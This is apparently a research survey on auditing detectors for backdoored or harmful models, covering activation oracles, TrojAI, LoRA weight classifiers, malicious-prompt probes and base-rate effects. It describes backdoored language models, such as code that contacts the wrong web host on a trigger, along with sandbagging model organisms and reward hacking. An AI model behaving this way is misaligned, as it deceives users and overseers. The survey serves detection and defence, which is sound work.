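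Detecting every harmful model while the false-positive rate stayed at 10% would raise the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%. A change to the library that lowers the verbalization rate could therefore still improve the detector if it also reduced false positives. Suppose that adding benign organisms cut the true-positive rate from 80% to 50% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. The share of correct alarms would rise from 14% to 34%, although the auditor would miss 10 harmful models instead of 4. It is unknown whether including benign roleplay has this effect.

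Establishing a low false-positive rate takes many clean models. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 of them could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Activation oracles

Some detectors give false reports even though they weren't trained on any model organisms. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor runs the audited model on a prompt, adds its activations to those of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and asks the oracle a question in plain language. The roughly one million training examples include questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification questions, and a task of predicting nearby text. All the activations used in training come from the original model, before any fine-tuning.

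Such an oracle hasn't learned a set of implanted behaviours that it could repeat, but it still answers when it can't read the activations. Karvonen and colleagues say it frequently guesses wrong. They didn't train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that some of these wrong answers were very repetitive. They gave a Qwen model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict the model's answers from its activations. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. This looks like a detector falling back on its prior, although the researchers didn't check whether those numbers were common in the training data. They also note that the right number could have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers.

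In another test, they gave the Qwen model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and took 54 neutral phrases that fitted its reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". When the problem was complete, the oracle still reported missing information for 59% of the phrases. It gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, so its reports gave almost no information about which version the model had seen. These are small tests of one family of oracles. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, adds that the oracles hallucinate confidently when pushed to be specific.

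Some of the poor results may come from the threshold. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that Qwen oracles often answer "No" regardless of the yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. But ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle could distinguish the cases fairly well despite its strong bias towards "No". A single correction wouldn't work for every question, because the oracle in the missing-information test more often erred towards reporting a problem.

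The training mix can also change how well an oracle ranks cases. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles trained with the same recipe on different data. The new data raised the AUC for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, from 0.808 to 0.950. It lowered the AUC on the other four tests, in one case from 0.856 to 0.712, and the average fell from 0.849 to 0.817. These changes can't be explained by a shifted prior, which would leave the ranking unchanged. But with only two oracles, chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

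### A blind spot instead of an echo

Training an oracle on an organism can make the oracle worse at finding that organism's secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy gave clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same general training tasks for every oracle.

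For the copies trained only on the game and willing to give clues, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", oracles also tended to miss the one they had been trained on and find the other.

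A linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify the secret word far more often than chance, so the information was still there. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuned weights from a group of middle layers, the probability it assigned to the right word recovered substantially. The failure therefore arose in how the oracle turned its activations into an answer.

A likely cause is that the secret word was present throughout training but never helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. This fits the earlier finding that Shenoy and colleagues' adapter under-reported a behaviour that every organism shared but no label mentioned. Introspection adapters also over-report the behaviours that their labels name. A detector's reports therefore seem to depend on what its training answers mention as well as on what is present in the models. The evidence for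 the blind spot comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the gap was smaller for copies trained to refuse requests for the secret.

### Training against wrong reports

Preference training (DPO), the main remedy Shenoy and colleagues tried, raised the share of correct reports. But they didn't publish false-positive rates on clean models with and without DPO, and they still list false positives as the method's first limitation.

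None of the preference pairs trained the adapter to report that there was nothing unusual. A builder could fix this by adding clean models to the preference stage, with "I have no unusual behaviour" as the preferred answer and the adapter's own hallucinations as the rejected ones. No published study appears to have tested this.

For one adapter, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions, which can be answered "no". They used 100 of the usual open questions, 24 yes-or-no questions about the model's general habits, 26 yes-or-no questions about whether the model had a described behaviour, and 50 questions about how the model would respond to a particular prompt.

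The adapter's accuracy of more than 90% on proposed behaviours may not hold for clean models. In training, a model for which the right answer was "no" always had some other behaviour, so the adapter could compare the proposed behaviour with the one it detected. A clean model has no such behaviour to compare. Errors also add up when an auditor asks about many behaviours. If the adapter wrongly answers "yes" to 10% of questions about clean models, and the errors are independent, asking about each of the 14 AuditBench behaviours would produce at least one false "yes" for 77% of clean models. The auditor must also think of a behaviour first, whereas open questions can reveal one that nobody suspected.

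### Letting a detector abstain

Abstention has worked well in one test of activation oracles. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten answers agreed. The filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but it raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%. For every 1,000 cases, this would cut wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but it would also discard about 283 correct ones.

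Every model in that test had a secret word, so the result doesn't show what the filter would do with a clean model. Requiring samples to agree removes errors that vary between samples, but a detector that repeats the same wrong answer will pass. The oracle that answered 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem might well pass. A tester could check this by running the filter on clean models and counting the false reports that remain.

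Bauer and colleagues argue that the original oracle's training questions may also have taught it to invent answers, because many of the correct answers are hard to recover from activations. They replaced these with questions about the next part of a model's reasoning, chosen so that the activations could plausibly contain the answer. This raised the oracle's overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They say the oracles still hallucinate frequently, even with further improvements.

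Shenoy and colleagues list calibration and abstention as future work for introspection adapters. Earlier experiments on language models that learned to say "I don't know" suggest that such labels help only if they are assigned to the cases a detector can't identify. An organism library could therefore use "nothing to report" for clean models and "I can't tell" for organisms whose behaviour the adapter repeatedly fails to find. If a builder used "nothing to report" for both, the adapter could learn to give that answer for any model it couldn't read, including a harmful one with a well-hidden behaviour.

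## Detectors trained to sort clean models from poisoned ones

Libraries built for backdoor detection normally include clean models, unlike the library of Shenoy and colleagues. The largest come from TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019. TrojAI used about equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, but its detectors still reacted to features unrelated to backdoors.

### Half clean, half poisoned

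TrojAI's test team, drawn from the US standards institute NIST and several partner laboratories, trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from simple malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The programme ran in rounds, each on one task, such as recognising road signs or answering questions. In a typical round, the team released a training set of labelled models and kept the test models on its servers. Research groups submitted their detectors as software, which the servers ran on the test models.

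The even split seems to have held within individual rounds as well as overall. In the image round of September 2022, 144 of the 288 training models had backdoors. In the Windows malware round of August 2024, the published counts imply that 231 of the 462 test models had them.

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way in response to a specific trigger. The detectors therefore had to find conditional behaviour, but didn't have to judge whether it was harmful. Many of the backdoors in Shenoy and colleagues' library are harmless quirks with triggers, and a model with one of these would count as poisoned under this definition.

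### How the programme scored detectors

Early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a detector gave to the right answer, so lower scores are better. Answering 50% for every model scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. Confident mistakes raise the score most. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of being poisoned scores 4.6, compared with 2.3 if it gives a 90% chance. Reese and colleagues report that the research groups spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities and learned to cap the extreme ones. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

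AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so a detector with a good AUC can still be unusable without adjustment. In the Windows malware round, the five best detectors had an average AUC of 0.72. The published counts show that they classified 83% of the poisoned models correctly but wrongly flagged 72% of the clean ones. In another malware round, a detector based on weight statistics also had an AUC of 0.72, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

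TrojAI's test sets had roughly the same split between clean and poisoned models as its training sets, so its scores don't measure how badly a prior of one half would fit a collection in which backdoors are rare.

### Detectors that learned their own round

Reese and colleagues tested how specialised the detectors had become by running submissions to three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from all three. One group's December detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. Another group's detectors became more general over time. Its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones.

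Some detectors also overfitted within a round. One group's second, third and fourth submissions to the February 2021 round scored very well on the training models and poorly on the test models. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the test models. Submissions generally did about as well on holdout models as on the test models, so the groups had not simply tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

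These comparisons all use cross-entropy, so they can't show whether a detector ranked the models from another round badly or only gave them badly calibrated probabilities.

The programme later released fewer training models to encourage more general detectors. Some rounds provided only one clean and one poisoned example.

### Training settings that can become shortcuts

Backdoored models and badly trained models both misclassify some inputs, so a detector can confuse the two. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme and were often ordinary misclassification errors. The test team tried to prevent this by releasing only models that were accurate enough. It also made the models as robust as it reasonably could against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, because a detector can mistake that weakness for a trigger.

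Like accuracy, any training setting that differs between the clean and poisoned classes can become a shortcut. Choosing settings at random helps, but chance differences remain in a small library. Suppose a builder flips a coin to decide whether each of 288 models, half of them poisoned, gets some option. About one time in 20, the shares of clean and poisoned models with that option will differ by roughly 12 percentage points or more. The September 2022 round had 65 recorded parameters that did not describe triggers. If all 65 were set by coin flips like this, about three would differ that much.

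In the February 2021 round, the test team had not controlled how often training images contained fog or rain, and the frequencies were very uneven. Detection accuracy seemed to vary with both, but Reese and colleagues say the imbalance prevents any meaningful conclusion. They had around 300 models, while the settings they examined allow about 900 million combinations. They also found that one group's detectors were more sensitive to models with few image classes and another group's to models with many. They attribute this difference to the groups' methods, not to the models.

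The September 2022 round was better balanced. Its test set had 216 models that varied in 141 settings, and the analysts kept 66 of these settings after removing irrelevant and redundant ones. Ninety-six detectors from six groups met the analysts' quality threshold, with an average AUC of 0.924. For each detector, the analysts trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings, to imitate the detector's results, and then measured how much each setting mattered.

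| Setting | Easier models | Harder models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of image classes | More than 15: 87% correct | Fewer than 15: 76% correct |
| Chance of fog in an image | 2% or less: 87% correct | More than 2%: 84% correct |
| Architecture (one group's detectors) | ResNet 50: 95% correct | MobileNet v2: 67% correct |

The type of trigger affected detection accuracy more than the number of classes or the weather did. Some backdoors responded to an Instagram-style filter over the image, and others to a small polygon. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on poisoned models without an Instagram trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes to a whole image are easier to detect than small, local ones.

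The detectors may have learned to recognise filters instead of backdoors in general, or filters may leave stronger traces in a model. The analysis doesn't show which. Either way, the average AUC of 0.924 applies only to this round's mix of triggers, and the same detectors would do worse against attackers who avoid filters.

### A linear classifier on the weights

Some groups looked for backdoors without running the models. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that a weighted sum of a model's weights is often enough to tell clean models from poisoned ones.

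The standard version of the method first subtracts the weights of the pretrained model from which the others were fine-tuned, then rescales the difference. It selects the 25 weight tensors (blocks of weights) that best separate the classes, and from these the 1,000 individual weights that best rank the training models. A logistic regression then learns a coefficient for each of the 1,000. If the models were instead trained from random weights, equivalent units can end up in any order, so the method sorts the values in each tensor to make the models comparable.

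Choosing so few weights from so many makes it likely that some match the labels by chance. Suppose a library has 20 clean and 20 poisoned models, each with 10 million weights that carry no information about backdoors. The best 1,000 weights would still each rank the 40 models with an AUC of about 0.86 or better. Testing on held-out models reveals these chance matches, but not a shortcut that holds across the whole round, because the held-out models share it.

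Another result from Huster and colleagues shows how hard it is to know what a weight-based detector has learned. They expected poisoned models to have larger weights, since a small trigger must have a strong effect. In the September 2022 round, the average size of the weights did not help tell the classes apart, but a classifier given the size of each tensor separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. They say they have no strong justification for why these features work. The classifier may have found traces of the backdoors or of some other difference in how the two classes were trained.

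Subtracting a shared starting model also makes the task easier than it may be in practice. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning every model from one source makes backdoors significantly easier to detect, which is one reason TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could. The organism libraries in earlier sections all use fine-tuning from a shared base, so a weight reader that does well on them has solved an easier problem than an auditor would face with a model but not its base.

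### Perfect scores on LoRA adapters

Two papers from 2026 report separating clean LoRA adapters from poisoned ones perfectly, using only their weights. In both papers, the clean adapters are much less varied than those an auditor would find on a public website.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics, such as how far one direction dominates the change in the weights, for each of four attention matrices and trained a logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three model families, the library had 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, as in their *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, and the test set had 50 of each. The detector made no errors on any family. The library's four-to-one ratio of clean to poisoned adapters made no difference to the verdicts, as theory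 predicts when the evidence is very strong.

The clean library adapters came from eight public datasets, 50 from each. The clean test adapters came from four of the same eight datasets, although the researchers used different samples. The test therefore shows that the detector recognises new adapters trained on familiar data, but it doesn't show how the detector treats clean adapters trained on other data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also don't say which ordinary data the poisoned adapters were trained on. If it differed from the clean adapters' data, the detector could have used that difference to tell the two groups apart.

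The adapters were also unusually uniform. Each changed the attention weights of only layer 21, at the same rank (a setting that limits how complex the change can be). The researchers had compared several layers and found that the classes separated much better late in the network. On their combined measure of separation, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. People who upload adapters have no reason to confine their changes to the layer that suits a detector. The researchers leave testing stronger differences between library and test adapters to future work.

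Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calibrated a detector on only 34 adapters, all for one text-classification task. The reported detection rates suggest that about 30 were poisoned and 4 were clean. The detector scores each adapter by how much its weight changes vary in size from one part to another, and this score alone separated the two classes perfectly. But four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Even if they had not been used to set the cutoff, classifying all four correctly would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

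Lelle then tried the detector on other kinds of adapter, and it failed in two different ways.

| Change from the original adapters | Ranking | Original cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 instead of 16 | Still perfect | Missed every poisoned adapter |
| Rank 32 instead of 16 | Still perfect | Flagged every clean adapter |
| Base model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion | AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 | No cutoff would restore the original accuracy |

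A new cutoff is enough to handle a change in an adapter's rank, which can be read from its configuration file. On the larger model, the random seed affected the weights more than the amount of poisoning did, and no similar statistic had an AUC above 0.70.

On a third base model, from the Llama family, the original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four others separated the classes perfectly. That test had only six adapters, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly in a given direction. Testing several statistics makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by chance.

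Lelle also built a detector that runs each adapter on test prompts and examines its answers. The same cutoff worked on the larger model and on the Llama model. When none of the test prompts resembled the trigger, the detector still caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters among the original ones, with no false positives.

### A clean partner for every backdoor

A builder can remove most differences between the classes by training clean and poisoned models in matched pairs. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, from November 2026, uses such pairs in part of its test set. Both models in a pair have the same random seed and tasks, and their training data differ only in the answers to tasks that contain the trigger phrase. The backdoor makes the poisoned model write code that contacts the wrong web host.

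The detector is a general-purpose language model that reads a one-page summary of the weight change and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It has no training on labelled backdoors, so it can't learn a shortcut from a library of them. Without the summary, it put the chance of a security problem at exactly 50% in all 20 trials, which directly measures its prior.

For models with all their layers fine-tuned, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored ones and 7 of 320 clean ones. It did far worse on LoRA adapters when given a summary of their weights, flagging none of the 48 backdoored or 48 clean ones. When the summary instead showed how each adapter changed the model's outputs on six ordinary tasks, the reviewer flagged 41 of the backdoored adapters and 1 clean one. The adapters had therefore learned the backdoor, but the reviewer could not detect it from the summary of their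 weights.

This result doesn't contradict the perfect scores, because the methods measure different things. The summary lists the words that a weight change affects most. Half of it was empty because it covers a part of the model that these adapters didn't change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* limits its conclusion to this summary and two LoRA set-ups. A useful next experiment would apply the 20 statistics of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues to matched pairs of adapters. If the detector still separated clean adapters from poisoned ones, differences in ordinary training data could not be the reason.

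The same experiments show that a cutoff chosen on a development set can be unreliable. One simple script used the lowest cutoff that flagged no clean model in development, but on the test set it flagged 26 of 320 clean models, or 8%. A logistic regression with a cutoff chosen the same way flagged no clean models but caught only 15 of the 47 backdoored ones. Its cutoff was too high, although it ranked the models well. A lower cutoff, chosen afterwards to match the language model's false-positive rate, caught 40.

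Because the language model has a written brief, it can also treat harmful and harmless conditional behaviours differently. It flagged none of 16 models with a harmless rule tied to a trigger, such as renaming a variable. In four cases its main finding was the harmless rule or something close to it, but it put the chance of a security problem at 10% or less. When the brief said that the change of web host was intended, it flagged only 1 of 47 models, most of which it had flagged before. A classifier trained only on clean and poisoned models cannot make this distinction.

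### When nobody can collect the harmful class

Some harmful models are illegal or unacceptable to make, even for research. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (July 2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute present a way to screen for image-model adapters that help people produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They trained only harmless adapters and used the apparent age of the people in the training images as a stand-in for the harmful class.

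The main library has 957 adapters for one image model. Of these, 300 were trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children, and the rest on subjects such as birds, scenes and textures. The detector uses the direction of the strongest change in each of several weight matrices. It identified the age group with an average AUC of 0.993. The AUC was 0.83 for adapters that generated faces of a given age only after a trigger phrase.

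Africa and colleagues took unusual care to keep the detector from using shortcuts. They chose each adapter's rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, then found that they could predict these settings no better than chance from the features the detector uses. The detector could therefore hardly have relied on them. All the age groups also came from one dataset of faces, which rules out differences in image source as a shortcut.

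Varying the rank matters in practice. In a survey of 63,288 public image adapters, Africa and colleagues found that 47% of those with a known rank had rank 16. A detector whose cutoff works only at rank 16, like the weight-based one that Lelle tested, would be unreliable for the other 53%.

A detector trained without harmful examples still needs labels for the right property. Africa and colleagues also tried novelty detection, which flags adapters unlike those it was trained on. It detected texture adapters with an AUC of 0.96 without training on any, but its AUC for age adapters was 0.49, no better than guessing.

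Age is also only part of what makes such an adapter harmful. The detector would probably give a high score to a harmless adapter trained on children's portraits, so a person would have to investigate each flagged adapter by other means. Africa and colleagues tested the detector only on harmless stand-ins and say that their results don't guarantee it would detect the real target. They propose using it as one layer of moderation, to help decide which adapters to review first.

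The class mix can strongly affect a detector's verdicts on unrelated adapters. Africa and colleagues applied the detector to 627 harmless adapters unrelated to age, and it never gave any age group a probability above 0.7, their cutoff for a confident verdict. Its highest probability averaged 0.367, close to the one-third that three equal classes would give. It seems to have fallen back on the class shares of its library, which here amounted to abstaining. If 80% of the age adapters had shown children, the same fallback would have given "child" a probability of about 0.8 on adapters for birds and textures, and the detector would have confidently flagged almost all of them.

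## Evidence from other classifiers where class and data source coincide

In the library of Shenoy and colleagues, an organism's behaviour category usually indicates whether it is harmful. Datasets in other fields have the same weakness when most examples of a class come from one source, such as one hospital or one collection of attacks. Researchers in those fields have far more data than builders of model organism libraries, and some have deliberately varied how strongly class and source are linked.

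### Malicious prompts

The closest case is a set of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs designed to make a language model misbehave. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones, and six both. The main classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

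Researchers usually test such a probe by cross-validation. They mix all the datasets, split the prompts into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The test prompts therefore come from the same datasets as the training prompts. A probe could score well by learning that emails from the Enron archive are benign and that prompts in the style of a certain attack collection are malicious.

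Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage. Fomin trained a probe on 16 of 17 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets left out, a drop of 8.4 percentage points. Across all four language models in the main comparison, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin also compared accuracy on each of those separately. Accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the probe hadn't trained on the dataset being tested.

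A probe trained on some of the benign Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained on none of them flagged 17.4%. One of the remaining datasets consists of about 10,000 emails that all contain attacks, so without Enron the probe probably learned to associate emails with attacks. When Dolly, a benign set of everyday instructions, was left out instead, the probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of Dolly's prompts, probably because similar benign datasets stayed in training.

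Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each meant to represent one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a coefficient, w. Fomin compared the coefficient from a probe trained on all the datasets with those from probes trained without one of them:

retention = the lowest value of w(without dataset i) / w(with all datasets), over every dataset i

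A feature that indicates malice in general should have a retention near 1. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, meaning that leaving out a single dataset removed more than half of the coefficient. This share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. On Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google, the share was 44% with a cutoff of 0.5.

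Six of the 14 features would have been hard to spot by inspection because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones. The coefficient of one of them shrank by 97% when Fomin left out a dataset that was half malicious and half benign.

These results don't prove that shortcuts caused the fall in AUC. Removing the 14 features only changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, and Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the loss. Performance also fell by 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, where recognising the dataset isn't enough to identify the class, so some of the fall is due to the difficulty of unfamiliar data.

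Shifted thresholds may account for another part. The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separate probes, and the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. If leaving out a dataset moves all of a probe's scores up or down, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. Such a shift can't affect the AUC within a single dataset, which ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six mixed datasets.

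An organism library resembles this benchmark, with behaviour categories in place of datasets. Harmful roleplays and sandbaggers are all harmful, benign roleplays and quirks are all harmless, and only the backdoors come close to being mixed. Testing a detector on held-back organisms from the same categories is like cross-validation. The equivalent of leaving out a source is to remove a whole category from training and test on it. Shenoy and colleagues have already trained adapters with one category missing, but the scores they compared, 40.5% and 25.6%, were on AuditBench, not on the missing category.

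Leaving out one category is too easy a test if a closely similar category stays in the library. Two of Fomin's datasets contain similar harmful requests. The probe detected 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin left out both. Quirks and backdoors are similar in this way, so a detector trained with quirks but without backdoors would already have been trained on many of the behaviours it was tested on.

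### Pneumonia and hospitals

An experiment on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the link between class and source while keeping the overall class share fixed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

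A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but covering it would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

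A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on one hospital did about as well on images from that hospital, with 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH. Most of the apparent gain from combining the hospitals therefore came from telling them apart.

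At Indiana, which supplied no images for training the pneumonia networks, the combined network had an AUC of 0.815. The single-hospital networks scored 0.756 and 0.725 there, so combining the data doesn't seem to have made the network worse. But the combined network's AUC of 0.931 at the hospitals it was trained on greatly overstated how well it would work elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. In the table below, "hospital alone" is the AUC that ranking patients only by hospital would give, calculated from the shares in the first column. The last two columns are the measured AUCs of the trained networks.

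| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | New images from both hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When one hospital had most of the pneumonia cases, the networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals and seemingly worse on images from Indiana. When the hospitals had equal shares, the networks scored almost the same on both sets. The overall share of cases never changed, so it can't explain these differences. The drop at Indiana is less certain than the rise at the other hospitals, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% intervals for the highest and lowest scores there overlap.

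The row with equal shares corresponds to a crossed library, where each category has as many harmful organisms as benign ones. The first and last rows are close to a separated library. A tester who used only held-back organisms would rate the separated library's detector higher, although it would probably do worse on anything new.

A single hospital can also contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient images from emergency-department images with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the scanner difference only after inspecting the images by hand. A behaviour category could contain a similar unnoticed split, for example if the training data for some of its organisms was written by one model and the data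 for the rest by another.

In 2023, *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reported another gap between hospitals. Networks that did well on a public set of children's X-rays from Guangzhou had average F1 scores up to 0.19 lower on images from a hospital in Hainan. F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Differences in how the hospitals diagnosed the children may explain part of the drop.

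### Malware and unrealistic class ratios

Work on Android malware shows how the class mix of a test set can inflate a detector's score. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested published detectors on 129,728 apps. It estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malware, but the detector MaMaDroid got its best published score on data that was 86% malware.

The score was again F1, which is calculated from precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, another name for the true-positive rate:

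F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common malware is, but recall doesn't. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If 90% of the test apps are malware, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.88. If 10% are malware, the same detector has a precision of 47% and an F1 of 0.59.

The effect on real detectors was larger. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90% of them malware, and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its F1 was 0.96 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.30 on one with 10%. For Drebin, another detector, the scores were 0.94 and 0.45. AuditBench is even more extreme because it has no harmless models, so precision on it would always be 100%.

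Class and source can also coincide in malware datasets when the malware and the harmless apps come from different periods. If the malware is older, a detector can separate the two by looking for Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. The detector MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.65 when the two classes came from different periods and 0.32 when they came from the same periods, with 10% malware in both cases.

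Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) got a different result in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps from five years. Taking the classes from different periods lowered Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30. A shortcut raises the score only when it also holds in the test data, so the effect may depend on which periods the researchers choose.

A realistic test needs a realistic share of malware, but the training data can have whatever share works best. Pendlebury and colleagues choose the training share by experiment. They set aside the last four months of the training data, with 10% malware, for validation. They discard harmless apps from the rest until malware makes up a somewhat larger share, then retrain the detector and score it on the validation data. They repeat this with larger shares and keep the one that scores best on the chosen metric (precision, recall or F1) without exceeding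 a limit on errors.

Kan and colleagues applied a version of this method to Drebin and to DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app. The table shows errors over four years of test apps.

| Malware in the training data | Drebin: false alarms | Drebin: missed malware | DeepDrebin: false alarms | DeepDrebin: missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 2,069 | 16,961 |
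| About 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 4,711 | 13,180 |
| Chosen for F1 (55% for Drebin, 20% for DeepDrebin) | 12,053 | 10,409 | 6,381 | 11,509 |
| 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 86,487 | 1,844 |

The right class mix for training depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 95% added about six false alarms for every miss it prevented. Its average F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.37, but the 95% version is still better for someone who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

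Elkan's theory suggests that lowering the cutoff could have much the same effect as retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues argue that retraining also changes the shape of the boundary between the classes, while a new cutoff only moves it. The error counts alone can't show how much of the change came from moving the boundary and how much from reshaping it.

The best share of malware in the training data for one dataset may not suit another. For Drebin's F1, the best share was 25% in the first study and 55% in the second, partly because the first study didn't try shares above 50%. In the second study, the best share raised F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. Malware also changed over time, and Drebin's F1 fell from 0.75 in the first three months of testing to 0.14 in the last three. Kan and colleagues recommend re-estimating the share of malware at regular intervals.

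### Balancing classes and groups

Library builders can make only a limited number of organisms, so they have to decide how many to make of each class. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, studied this choice for decision trees. For each of 26 datasets, they fixed the number of training examples and varied the originally rarer class's share across 13 values from 2% to 95%. They corrected the trees' outputs for the altered share so that the shifted prior would not distort the comparison.

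Training on the natural class share generally gave a low error rate, and training on an even split generally gave a good AUC, though neither was best for every dataset. For trees trained on an even split, the correction lowered the error rate by 10.6% in relative terms and worsened results on only one dataset.

Since changing the prior doesn't affect AUC, the benefit of an even split probably comes from having more examples of the rarer class. Decision trees trained on the natural class proportions misclassified 41.4% of rare-class cases and 10.1% of common-class cases. According to Weiss and Provost, this is because an algorithm that maximises accuracy favours the common class, and because a small sample of the rare class may not include every form it takes.

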